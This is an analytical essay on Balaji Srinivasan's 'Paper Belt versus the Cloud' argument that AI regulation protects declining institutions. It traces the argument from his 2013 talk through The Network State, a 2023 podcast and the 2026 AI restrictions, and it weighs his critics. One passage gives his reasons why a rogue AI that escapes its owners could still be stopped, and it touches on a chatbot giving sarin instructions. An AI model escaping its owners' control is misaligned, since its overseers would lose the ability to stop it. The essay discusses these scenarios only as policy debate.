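# The Paper Belt and the Cloud: Balaji Srinivasan's account of the fight over AI regulation

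## What Srinivasan means by the Paper Belt and the Cloud

"Paper Belt" is Balaji Srinivasan's name for the older American centres of power in law, the press, universities, finance and entertainment. Srinivasan, an investor and writer, modelled it on "Rust Belt", the nickname for the country's declining industrial region, because he thinks these institutions are declining too, as they lose business to the internet. He and others have since applied the idea to AI regulation, describing new rules as an effort by fading incumbents to hold back the technology that is replacing them. "The Paper Belt versus the Cloud" is shorthand for this view, with "the Cloud" meaning internet companies, online communities and cryptocurrency networks that have no fixed territory. Srinivasan's own pairings were Silicon Valley against the Paper Belt in 2013 and the Network against the State in 2022. Some companies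 that were on his side in the first pairing are on the other side in the second.

Srinivasan co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl and was later a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to a biography the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2022) published with an interview. He now runs Network School, a residential community for technologists.

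### The 2013 talk

Srinivasan set out the idea in *Silicon Valley’s Ultimate Exit*, a 2013 talk at the Startup School of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches new companies. He began by asking whether the United States had become the Microsoft of nations, an analogy that The Seasteading Institute's *Balaji Srinivasan on Silicon Valley’s Ultimate Exit* singles out for praise. He recalled that in 1998 Bill Gates said the competitor he feared was some people in a garage, who turned out to be Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They could not have reformed Microsoft by taking jobs there, since it already had 26,000 employees. Instead they started Google, and Microsoft then copied them.

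He then turned to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways members can respond to an organisation in decline. They can use voice, which means trying to change it from within, or exit, which means leaving. In Srinivasan's examples, voice in open-source software is a patch and exit is a fork, a separate copy that other programmers develop in their own direction. A customer can complain or shop elsewhere, an employee can propose a turnaround plan or found a startup, and a citizen can vote or emigrate. Srinivasan's father, who grew up on a dirt floor in India, emigrated because his vote could not have repaired the Indian economy in his lifetime. Loyalty also affects the choice, and Srinivasan divided it into voluntary patriotism and involuntary lock-in.

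At this point in the talk, Srinivasan introduced the Paper Belt, his name for the four cities that he said ran the United States after the Second World War. He said Silicon Valley was now reinventing the industries of all four.

| City | What it stands for | Products that Srinivasan named as challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Higher education | Khan Academy, Coursera, Udacity |
| New York | Advertising, books, Wall Street, newspapers | AdWords, Twitter, Blogger, Facebook, Kindle, Aereo |
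| Los Angeles | Film and music | Napster, iTunes, BitTorrent, Netflix, Spotify, YouTube |
| Washington | Laws and regulations, including state and local ones | Uber, Airbnb, Stripe, Square, Bitcoin |

The entries for Washington differ from the rest. Netflix competes with film studios for viewers and Coursera competes with universities for students, but Uber makes a taxi commission's rules harder to enforce rather than competing with it. Srinivasan drew that conclusion himself when he doubted that the US government could still ban whatever it wanted. He therefore makes two claims in the talk, that new products will take the old industries' customers and that they will get around the law. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the other, as with Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet and attracted customers but lost in the Supreme Court the year after the talk.

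Srinivasan expected a backlash, which he called the Paper Jam. Journalists and politicians would blame Silicon Valley for a weak economy that he attributed to bailouts, bankruptcies and wars, and they would warn that machines were about to take everyone's job. He said the emerging meme was that rule by technologists would be "rule by Terminators". He answered with an argument about prices. Mobile phones started as a toy for Wall Street and ended up helping some of the poorest people in the world, because the first rich buyers pay for the fixes and the scale that make a product cheap. Tuition, housing and medical care, the Paper Belt's goods, had become more expensive. This is a fair point about consumers, but it does not answer the worry about jobs, since people who lose their wages to a technology may be unable to afford the products it makes cheaper.

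Srinivasan did not think that argument would settle the matter, and he thought it unwise to fight a side that had aircraft carriers. He proposed to "build an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology", and to leave everyone who likes the existing order in peace. Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, a sympathetic report on the talk, also stresses this restraint. People could exit at whatever level they preferred. Page wanted a part of the world for unregulated experiments, Peter Thiel backed floating cities and Elon Musk planned a colony on Mars, but reading Reddit instead of watching television was a small exit too. Software would lower the barriers to exit. If anyone can print a medical device or a drone at home, an agency that exists to ban goods has little left to do, and if people hold their savings in Bitcoin, a government cannot easily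 seize them.

Srinivasan also argued that exit helps those who stay, because a small country can risk trying something new and other countries can copy what works. He thought they should copy Singapore's health care, for example. This is the most attractive part of the talk. It depends only on having some places where people can try a different rule and some way to confine the damage there if the rule turns out badly, not on the Paper Belt being corrupt or even mistaken.

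The idea of the cloud comes from *Software is Reorganizing the World* (Srinivasan, 2013), an essay published in *Wired* in November of the same year, which does not use the term "Paper Belt". Srinivasan argued that hundreds of millions of people had already "migrated to the cloud": they spent hours a day with distant friends and did not know their neighbours. He measured closeness by the number of links between two people in a social network, not by miles. These online groups were starting to meet in person, on a rough scale of ten people for a year in a shared house, a hundred for a few months in a startup incubator, and a thousand for a few days at a software conference. He reasoned that no scientific law caps the size or duration of such gatherings, so cloud towns, cloud cities and eventually cloud countries might follow. The absence of a cap is weak evidence that a country will form,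 and he admitted that the outcome was unclear. The essay treats Silicon Valley as only the place over which the technology cloud happens to hover.

### From four cities to a "left-authoritarian network"

Nine years later, in *The Network State* (2022), Srinivasan used "Paper Belt" for a group of people more than for a group of cities. It became one name for a "left-authoritarian network" that he says controls the American state from outside. Its most important members are professors, activists, bureaucrats and journalists. Bureaucrats ordinarily count as part of the state, but Srinivasan groups them with the others because they can keep their positions after an election. Tenure protects civil servants and professors, tax exemption protects foundations, and special classes of shares protect the families that own newspapers, so voters can replace the president without removing any of them.

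They work, he says, by getting officials to act for them. When journalists speak of an article's "impact", they mean that it led to a new rule or that somebody lost a job. He writes that the Soviet Union had a state-controlled press, whereas America got "a press-controlled state", and he dates the change to Watergate, when newspapers brought down a president. Watergate is a weaker example than he suggests. Reporters exposed a good deal, but a special prosecutor, the Supreme Court and an elected Congress forced Richard Nixon out, all parts of the formal state that he says is steered from elsewhere.

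Srinivasan takes much of this from Curtis Yarvin, a blogger and the leading figure of the anti-democratic movement known as neoreaction or the Dark Enlightenment. He credits Yarvin with documenting the power of these unelected groups, and he uses "Paper Belt" interchangeably with Yarvin's term "the Cathedral". The names differ only in emphasis. "Paper Belt" stresses technological backwardness, "Cathedral" holiness, "regime" illegitimacy, and "American establishment" lasting power. Yarvin's own definition is narrower: Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022), a hostile account of the movement, quotes him as saying that the Cathedral is a short way to say "journalism plus academia". Srinivasan also includes the people who write and enforce regulations, so his version fits a dispute about regulators more easily.

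The other change concerns Silicon Valley. In the talk, Srinivasan contrasted a Google data centre, which represented the well-run future, with a ruined building in Detroit, which represented Washington's rule. In the book, he argues that left-authoritarians took over large parts of the big technology companies during the 2010s by using press coverage to push executives into firing some people and moderating what others could post. Econlib's *Balaji-land*, a review of the book, observes that this makes the line between state and network look blurred in America, because the same faction uses both. A large AI company could therefore fall on either side of Srinivasan's line, even though it is a technology company.

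### God, State and Network

Srinivasan's wider theory is about powers great enough to keep people in order, which he calls Leviathans, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In The Network State's *God, State, Network*, he explains three of them by asking why people do not steal. He says people feared God in the 1800s and the police in the 1900s. In this century the Network increasingly prevents theft, because an online crowd would shame the thief or because nobody can spend a cryptocurrency without its private key, the secret number that authorises a payment.

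Srinivasan's argument rests mostly on encryption. A government can devalue its own currency with a keystroke, but to take a person's bitcoin it has to find out who holds it and where they live, establish that it has jurisdiction there, send officers to extract the password, and repeat this for each person. The careful version of his claim is that encryption makes coercion harder. He says a cheap army of AI police drones could make it easier again, and he thinks China may one day be able to build one. The reasoning works for money and messages because these are information, but encryption gives much less protection to land, buildings or human bodies. He lists other areas where he thinks the Network's methods beat the State's, including remote work, servers that a company can move between countries with a few clicks, and contracts that software enforces in place of a court.

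One of his cases complicates the scheme. In January 2021 the large technology companies removed Donald Trump from their platforms, and Srinivasan counts this as a victory of Network over State. But he identifies the Network here as "the US establishment", the group he elsewhere calls the Paper Belt. The opposition between Network and State is therefore different from the one between Silicon Valley and the Paper Belt. A "network" in the book can be a cryptocurrency that no one controls, a handful of very large companies or a circle of like-minded journalists, and the argument for trusting the first does not apply to the others.

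He also concedes that the Network "does not win every conflict with the State", and that the State wins many of them. His examples include the arrest of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, the pursuit of Julian Assange and Edward Snowden, China's crackdown on cryptocurrency, the European Union's data-protection law, covid lockdowns that kept digital nomads at home, and the Chinese Communist Party's humbling of founders such as Jack Ma of Alibaba. He also lists the field of AI ethics. He often adds that people found a way to escape, as when founders left San Francisco by working remotely and ambitious Chinese founders moved abroad. Because each side wins some conflicts, his theory predicts a long contest but gives no general rule for who will win it.

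Srinivasan also contrasts the two sides by temperament, saying that people of the Network start by writing code and want nobody to have power over them, while people of the State start by passing laws and want power over others. He calls this "a caricature" and grants that there are good people of the State, bad people of the Network, and legitimate uses of a little coercion against bad actors. This concession matters for arguments about regulation because it shifts the dispute from whether the state may coerce at all to which harms are serious enough to justify coercion.

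### Three poles and the network state

In *NYT, CCP, BTC*, part of The Network State, Srinivasan expands the two sides into three poles. NYT, for *The New York Times*, stands for the American establishment, CCP for the Chinese Communist Party, and BTC, the symbol for Bitcoin, for the global internet. Each has its own source of truth (paper, party or protocol), economy (the dollar, the digital yuan or cryptocurrency) and ideology (which he calls Woke Capital, Communist Capital or Crypto Capital). In his account, the newspaper directs the American state and the party leads the Chinese one, while Bitcoin stands outside all states and gives dissidents in both countries something to rally around. The Paper Belt is another name for the NYT pole, and the BTC pole is the book's closest equivalent to "the Cloud". He claims that no other coalition has enough people and technical talent to survive as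 an independent power. That leaves the European Union without a pole of its own, even though he cites its data-protection law as an example of a state beating the Network.

Srinivasan proposes the network state as a way out of this contest. He defines it informally as "a highly aligned online community with a capacity for collective action" that pools its members' money to buy land around the world and eventually wins diplomatic recognition from existing states. The slogan is "cloud first, land last", to which he adds "but not land never". A founder gathers people online, organises them to act together, and builds trust through meetings and an internal economy based on cryptocurrency. The members then buy apartments, houses and later towns, link them online, and publish a census of population, income and property that outsiders can check. He thinks recognition is within reach because most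 countries are small. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 55% have fewer than ten million people and 20% have fewer than one million.

The full definition, given in The Network State's *On Network States*, adds conditions about the community itself. It needs a recognised founder and a "moral innovation", a principle that its members think good and the rest of the world thinks bad, or the reverse. A society that bans sugar would qualify. Members consent to its government by signing a "social smart contract", software that gives an administrator limited power over their digital accounts. If a member misbehaves, the administrator might freeze their deposit and lock them out of the community's electronic doors. Anyone may leave at any time, and this freedom serves the purpose that elections serve in a democracy, because Srinivasan thinks a government is legitimate when the people under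 it chose to be there.

Until the community gains recognition, the surrounding country still handles physical crime, and that country's laws still apply on every plot the community owns. So the plan for leaving existing states needs their permission both along the way and at the end. Network School has already run into this problem. In July 2026, the Malaysian government closed its site in Forest City, a development in southern Malaysia, over alleged administrative violations. The closure came soon after accusations that the school was hosting Israelis, whom Malaysia does not admit. Ang (2026), in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*, reported that Kazakhstan would take the school in. Srinivasan signed a five-year memorandum with the Kazakh government, which hopes the project will help make the country a regional centre for AI.

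## Srinivasan's argument that AI regulation protects the old institutions

Srinivasan brought AI into this scheme in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In "Biasing AI with AI Bias", a short passage of The Network State, he explains why he counts the field of AI ethics among the State's victories over the Network. Researchers in the field look for unfair treatment by AI systems, such as a hiring program that scores women lower than men, and propose corrections. Srinivasan calls it a "pseudofield" and thinks its real purpose is to let members of the American establishment monitor engineers, as Soviet commissars once did.

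Srinivasan says AI ethicists usually argue about whether an output is good or bad rather than whether it is true or false, and so claim moral authority over a technical subject. He expects the reply that somebody always has to choose the training data and the settings, so there is no unbiased algorithm to protect. He accepts that engineers have this discretion, but objects that choices that would otherwise vary will all favor the same approved views, and that a few zealots at Google could then distort the search results of billions of people. He considers this worse than Baidu, the Chinese search engine that openly filters results for the Communist Party, because the Americans say they are acting for the powerless.

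Srinivasan's worry about scale is reasonable, but it applies to whoever controls Google's rankings, with or without an ethics team. His own remedies, a rival that breaks Google's monopoly or an algorithm that outsiders can inspect, would work no matter who is in control. His main example is also hypothetical. He says that reports from 2021 of corruption and neo-Nazis in Ukraine would have become "disinformation" by mid-2022 "if the AI bias people had their way". He also calls this supervision a victory for the State, which is odd because the supervisors work for private companies. When the same companies removed Trump from their platforms, also under pressure from the press, he counted it as a victory for the Network.

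### The argument of December 2023

Officials had entered the story by the end of 2023. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and Srinivasan attacked it in a long podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, in remarks he dated to 11 December. He talks fast and digresses a good deal, but his case against regulation comes down to five premises:

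1. AI threatens the incomes of people in licensed and unionised work, including lawyers, doctors, journalists and screenwriters, and these people will seek political protection.
2. The officials who regulate AI want control of it and do not care about safety.
3. People who sincerely worry about AI safety supply those officials with a justification.
4. A narrow rule grows into a broad one.
5. Development then moves to China, or to decentralised networks that Washington cannot reach.

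If all five are true, rules made in the name of safety will protect the old institutions for a while and cause America to lose its lead, without making anyone safer.

Srinivasan makes claims about both motives and consequences. The first kind covers what officials want and why lawyers or screenwriters lobby, and the second covers whether AI will undercut these professionals' fees, whether rules will grow and whether developers will leave. The two kinds of claim can be true independently. A rule that sincere people wrote can still grow until it does harm, and a medical association that wants to protect its members' fees may still be right that a diagnostic program needs testing. Srinivasan faults safety advocates only for failing to foresee how others will use their arguments, not for bad faith.

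Srinivasan says programmers took up AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot as soon as these appeared because they need no licence to work. He thinks doctors and lawyers can resist AI for longer because they have licences and powerful lobbies. Hollywood screenwriters, journalists and artists were already complaining. He considers this work overpriced compared with what somebody in India, South America or the Midwest can now do with an Android phone and generative AI. Because many of these professionals vote Democratic, he calls AI part of an "economic apocalypse for blue America". He compares them to the factory workers whose jobs went to China ten or twenty years earlier, and expects them to respond with protectionism.

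The incentive Srinivasan describes is real. Screenwriters had won limits on the studios' use of AI just that autumn, though they did so through a strike and a contract, without a regulator. But the rule he was attacking, which covered the training of the very largest models, would not protect lawyers, who would need a rule about who may give legal advice. Srinivasan has to assume that a general AI regulator would end up serving the professions, so his argument about jobs depends on his claim that rules expand over time.

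Srinivasan says of officials, "They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control." He cites the government's record on safety as evidence. He considers it a reasonable hypothesis that American money paid for the research in Wuhan that produced the covid virus, he thinks Washington risked nuclear war with Russia over eastern Ukraine, and he says nobody lost a job over either. He also points out that Washington was going after cryptocurrency, self-driving cars and AI at the same time, which he attributes to the shock of social media. He says officials want to "freeze the current social order in amber". He finds it incoherent that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended limits on chip sales to China as a way to keep America ahead while the same administration set out to slow AI at home.

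None of this shows what the people who wrote the AI order wanted. The origin of covid is still disputed, and recklessness in one agency is poor evidence of insincerity in another. The two policies he finds incoherent also fit together if officials believed AI was dangerous, since they would want to keep it from a rival and watch it at home. A better version of his claim doesn't depend on officials' motives. If officials face no consequences when they endanger the public, they have little reason to be careful with a new power, even if they are sincere.

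He calls safety advocates "useful idiots", a phrase often attributed to Lenin, and hopes that Labenz won't take offence. He thinks they have not asked what a government does with a power after the original fear has faded. He argues from analogy, saying that fear of nuclear terrorism led to airport security queues for Americans, and that fear of nuclear accidents left them with nuclear weapons but little of the cheap electricity. He adds that Silicon Valley had lobbied for the regulation that would "come back and choke it", an early form of the accusation of regulatory capture that others later made against the AI company Anthropic.

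His evidence that development will move is mostly historical. Film-makers went to southern California partly to escape Thomas Edison's patents, and made enough money there to fight him in court. Indian drug companies ignored Western patents for years and built one of the world's largest generic-drug industries. Record companies destroyed Napster but had to negotiate with Spotify, a European company that already had users in Europe. Srinivasan wants India to follow its drug industry's example with "generic AI", by letting developers train on any film, song or book and leaving foreign owners to sue in Indian courts. China has other advantages. Its government can order people to label data for small payments in digital yuan, and its factories can copy American robots and build them in bulk. San Francisco would then become the Xerox PARC of AI. Xerox PARC was the laboratory that invented much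 of the personal computer but left other companies to profit from it.

These cases show that an industry can grow where enforcement is weak. But they all concern patents and copyright, which protect an owner's income, and a country that ignores them gains at a foreigner's expense. A country that ignores a safety rule takes on the danger itself, so it has more reason to write a similar rule. Spotify also ended up paying for licences. Srinivasan's broader point still holds. He says engineers think of computing power as the bottom layer of their work, but the law lies beneath it, and "if you're really serious about technology, you need your own sovereignty."

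### The premise Labenz questioned

Labenz, who described himself as a techno-optimist libertarian on almost every issue, found much of this argument plausible but objected that it treats AI as a normal technology. If AI systems became more capable than any individual person within ten years, as the heads of the leading laboratories expected, a forecast about lawsuits in Indian courts would miss the main problem. So the argument needs a sixth premise, that AI will stay under human control without much help from the state.

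Srinivasan defended that premise with limits drawn from mathematics and engineering. Tiny initial differences in a chaotic system grow too quickly for anyone to predict the outcome far ahead, so people could design systems that even a superintelligence could not forecast. An AI cannot forge a digital signature without the private key unless someone breaks the underlying mathematics. It also needs hardware. Apple or Google can send a software update to a billion devices, so a few executives could shut down a rogue program. To survive without people, a program would need robots to dig ore, build data centres and fight off attackers. Even Bitcoin, the nearest thing to software that nobody can switch off, runs only because millions of people keep it going. Srinivasan thought the robot scenario was a long way off, though he would not call it "completely impossible".

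These points all concern an AI that escapes its owners. They have little bearing on an owner who uses AI to hurt people, which is a more ordinary reason to regulate. Srinivasan responded briefly to that worry, saying that a chatbot that explains how to make sarin gas is "just a search engine". That holds only as long as the chatbot gives no more help than a search engine would, which a government could check by asking for test results.

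### The executive order and the "software FDA"

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required roughly that. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). They had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and hand over the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No public model had reached 10^26 operations at the time.

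"Software FDA" is the wrong description of the order, because the order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. A company had to disclose alarming test results, but the reporting rule still let it release the model. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, keeps a new drug off the American market until its maker has convinced the agency that the drug is safe and effective.

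Srinivasan meant it as a forecast. He called the order "just the beginning of their attempts" to build such an agency, and he compared it to the first income tax form, which was simple and concerned only the very rich. History supports him on the income tax, whose top federal rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% five years later. "Slippery slope isn't a fallacy," he says. "It's literally how things work." He also mocked the threshold by comparing it to the claim, wrongly attributed to Bill Gates, that 640 kilobytes of memory should be enough for everybody.

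The joke contains a serious argument, because a fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies as computation gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of computation halves every two years. A training run that costs $100 million when the government sets the threshold will cost about $3 million ten years later, and a rule meant for a handful of very large companies will cover a modest startup. The order also required the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, so the secretary could have lowered or raised the threshold without a vote in Congress.

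Moving from requiring reports to requiring permission is a bigger step than raising a tax rate. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from companies, while a licensing system would probably have needed a new act of Congress. Biden's order never led to licensing, because Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The podcast Law, disrupted cites the revocation as a sign of the new administration's early hostility to regulation.

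The revocation is awkward for two of Srinivasan's claims. He had said that slippery slopes are how things work, but the order lasted less than fifteen months. He had also argued that voters can replace a president without dislodging the people who really govern, yet an election led to the end of the rule he was complaining about. In Hirschman's terms, opponents succeeded through voice and did not need to exit. Srinivasan could fairly answer that an executive order is the easiest kind of rule to undo, since it takes one signature, whereas the income tax rests on a constitutional amendment and the FDA has statutes and a permanent staff. His prediction about growth is therefore more plausible for a law that creates an agency than for the order he chose as his example.

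### Others who use the frame

Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, has applied Srinivasan's term "Paper Belt" to AI policy most directly. The newsletter's *The Network State Review Part 1* praises Srinivasan as a moral thinker and says the two men have "extremely similar understandings of political economy". In *America's Growth Addiction*, part one of his series "Paper Belt and Silicon Road", Chau (2024) defines the Paper Belt as "the people in charge of regulating AI" and the Silicon Road as the culture of the founders and engineers who build it. Chau had recently moved to Washington, where he found that process and appearances mattered more than anything else.

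Chau thinks both sides are addicted to growth. A startup has to keep adding staff and capital. In Washington the biggest coalition wins, so the Paper Belt keeps recruiting from elected offices, the civil service, the media and older industries. Companies can change sides. As they grow and age, they become able and willing to use political power against competitors, which makes them part of the Belt. This improves on Srinivasan's version, in which left-wing activists and the press captured the technology companies from outside. Chau's explanation doesn't require capture and applies to companies of any politics, so it can explain why a successful AI company might ask for regulation. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, since any company that supports a rule can count as a new member of the Belt.

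Chau's account of motive is also more generous. According to From the New World's *Locke Versus the Apocalypse*, the second part of the series, people in the Paper Belt believe that unchecked capitalism and technology lead to exploitation, anarchy or even extinction. They see consensus as an act of altruism, and will impose it by censorship or force if they have to. On this reading, regulators are sincere about safety, and Chau objects to their method. His argument therefore doesn't need Srinivasan's weakest premise, that officials don't care.

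Others make related arguments without using the name. a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from Srinivasan's former firm Andreessen Horowitz, also compares AI licensing and bans on open-source models with nuclear policy, but it presents the conflict as one between small builders and trillion-dollar companies. According to StationLM's *Replay 2025*, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked pre-approval systems for AI in a 2025 interview and also took up Srinivasan's remark that AI is "polytheistic", meaning there will be many strong systems and no single ruler.

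In July 2026 Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) of Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency, described open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as "fronts in the same fight" against technology that governments can block at a single point. They were arguing against Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, who had suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism". Van Valkenburgh replied that nobody had called Linux communist, although it and other open-source programs had wiped out the profit margins of proprietary ones. This dispute is between a cryptocurrency group and an AI company, so neither side belongs to the Paper Belt unless OpenAI now counts as part of it.

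### Srinivasan's later statements and the restrictions of 2026

Since the revocation, Srinivasan has returned to parts of the argument. In August 2025, *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025) traced the press's hostility towards technology companies to the collapse of its business model, applying his claim about threatened incomes to journalists. On 28 January 2026, *Coinbase's First CTO Says Crypto Will Outlive Silicon Valley* (Okoth, 2026) reported his warning that taxation and regulation could bring down Silicon Valley's venture capital system, and that cryptocurrency networks would succeed it. He was mainly criticising California's proposed tax on billionaires, not AI rules. *'Not Your Keys, Not Your Bots'* (2026) reports his suggestion in February that private keys may determine who commands advanced AI and robots. The owner, not a regulator, would then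 have the power to stop a machine.

The American government took a much harsher measure than Biden's in June 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic announced that it would "abruptly disable" its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users because the government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. The order cited national security but gave the company no specific details, according to a Reuters report in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the dispute had split Trump's supporters in the technology industry by the end of the month. It also noted that American laboratories could now face a speed limit that their Chinese rivals did not, which is close to what Srinivasan predicted in 2023.

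The June order is better evidence for "AI control" than anything Srinivasan could point to in that interview, because it took products away from people who were already using them, with little explanation. But it does not fit his account of where such control comes from. The administration that issued it had scrapped Biden's order and counted technology investors among its allies, and the order brought no obvious benefit to lawyers, doctors or screenwriters. The government used export controls, an existing power to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, rather than the 10^26 threshold, which had been gone for nearly seventeen months.

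In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distillation, which means sending a rival's model huge numbers of queries to copy its abilities. Kratsios said the company had disguised the queries and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that within hours Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said open-source development did not excuse taking American intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. An Indian company that trained "generic AI" on Hollywood films, as Srinivasan proposed, might face US sanctions as well as lawsuits in Indian courts.

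## Who holds power, and who wants AI regulated

Srinivasan's critics first dispute that he and his allies are outsiders held back by an old establishment, because people who talked about leaving the American state now advise it, fund its politicians and sell to it. The historian Quinn Slobodian made this argument in Project Syndicate in June 2024, calling such people "techno-contractors, submitting the next invoice to the Paper Belt". His first example was Srinivasan, who in early 2017 deleted his Twitter history, including years of attacks on government, while Donald Trump's new administration was considering him as head of the Food and Drug Administration. Peter Thiel, who was helping to pick the cabinet, had declared in 2009 that libertarians should find an escape from politics. By 2024 Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, drew nearly half its revenue from public money.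 Marc Andreessen treated the state as an enemy in his 2023 manifesto, yet his venture capital firm, where Srinivasan had been a partner, spent far more on lobbying than other funds and backed companies seeking defence contracts.

A charge of hypocrisy does not make Srinivasan's predictions wrong. Someone who thinks the FDA does harm has a good reason to want to run it, and a company can sell software to the army while disliking the Commerce Department. Slobodian's evidence is a stronger objection to the idea of two separate camps. In Hirschman's terms, these investors chose voice, and they had much more of it than most citizens.

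Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, published in June 2026, that the venture capitalists wanted access all along. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz explained in July 2024 why they were backing Trump. They criticised Joe Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust, but they also dwelt on the people who would not see them, including Biden and the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whom they had asked for a meeting at least half a dozen times. Jason Calacanis, another investor, told an interviewer that Silicon Valley had turned on Biden "because Biden didn't return their calls". Trump gave Andreessen and Horowitz a three-hour dinner and confirmed that he would repeal Biden's AI order. Two years later his administration restricted AI models more severely than Biden had, and Masnick could find no public regret from Andreessen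 or Horowitz.

Calacanis added that he was explaining other people's view, not his own. He also described access as a way to get a bad regulation changed, so Masnick's distinction between wanting access and wanting a policy is less clear than he suggests. Some of Trump's technology allies also objected to the June restrictions. But Masnick's criticism of Andreessen and Horowitz is fair, because they had said they feared a government that would hold back powerful models and then kept quiet when one did.

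Gil Duran, a journalist, thinks the whole project is an attack on democracy. His New Republic article *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of “Blues”* describes Srinivasan's proposal for a "Gray" tribe of technologists to control parts of the city. Republicans ("Reds") could come in, but "no Blues" (liberal voters) "should be welcomed there". Srinivasan also imagined public screenings of films about abuses by Blues. On his site, The Nerd Reich, Duran calls the places that the network state movement wants to build "fascist cities".

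That word fits badly with a community that people join by contract and can leave whenever they like. It fits the San Francisco plan better, because the Blues already live there. In 2013 Srinivasan had promised to leave in peace everyone who liked the existing order. Duran's criticism also applies to AI policy. AI regulation is popular, but someone who regards half the electorate as a hostile tribe will not give a law much credit for its popularity.

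### Who asks for rules

In a May 2025 survey of likely voters, more than 70% wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026). That December, a Navigator Research poll found that support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 percentage points. Neither figure is broken down by party, but if Democrats made up half of the voters in the first survey and all of them said yes, more than 40% of the other voters must have said yes too. These polls are good evidence that demand for regulation extends well beyond professors, journalists and civil servants, but weak evidence about which rules people want or how much they would give up for them.

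Battelle Media's *The Data Center Debate Rages. Will It Change the Course of History?* (2026) recounts that Congress almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that when Trump issued an executive order against such laws anyway, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida and usually a Trump loyalist, called it "bad policy and even worse politics". The Jerusalem Post, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, has backed a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban the construction of new data centres.

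Opposition to data centres is trickier evidence, because somebody who votes against one over her electricity bill has expressed no opinion on whether the government should test AI models. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). About 70% of Americans oppose having one built in their community, and Silver Bulletin's *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026) suggests that much of the public's unease about AI has gone into this issue. But people also have ordinary reasons to object. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, mention the use of land where housing is scarce, and they worry that the fight over buildings distracts from the power of the companies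 that own them. State of AI describes two Democrats unseating utility regulators in Georgia, mainly over power bills, and Tucson's city council voting 7–0 against a project linked to Amazon, mainly over water. (The Tucson project went ahead through the county.)

Support for government action among AI companies' own staff is awkward for Srinivasan's theory, which casts those companies as the regulators' victims. In July 2026, 1,324 staff signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories are self-selected, so their number doesn't show what most AI staff think. Internet Governance Project (2026), a research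 group scornful of the letter, notes that Anthropic signed as well, and that a worldwide slowdown would need the cooperation of China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips. That may be a good objection to the plan, but it doesn't make the AI staff who signed the letter members of the Paper Belt.

The old institutions have also pushed for regulation. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy with the support of the state's social workers' association, reserving the work for licensed professionals. Srinivasan expected threatened professions to seek this kind of rule, though the association could also point to real dangers for patients. A year earlier, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill about the safety of the largest AI models, which he vetoed. The bill would have done nothing for actors' wages, so the union's support is some evidence that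 people with a grievance about jobs will join a campaign about safety.

Publishers, authors and artists have mostly gone to court. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American copyright cases against AI companies. He represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. In September 2026 the US government intervened in the combined litigation against OpenAI, in which *The New York Times* is a plaintiff, and argued that AI training is fair use. Srinivasan holds that the newspaper directs the state, but in this case the state argued against the newspaper.

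The professions and publishers want protection, and some have won it, but their demands are mainly about licences and copyright. Much of the pressure for rules on the most powerful models comes from voters and from people who build those models.

### Who imposed controls in 2026

Srinivasan's supporters can cite Andreessen, who says officials in Washington told him during Biden's presidency that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". By his account, they said the government would protect these companies from competition and dictate what they did. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, revived the story in March 2026. Andreessen has a stake in AI regulation, but if he remembers the conversation correctly, it supports the claim that officials wanted control.

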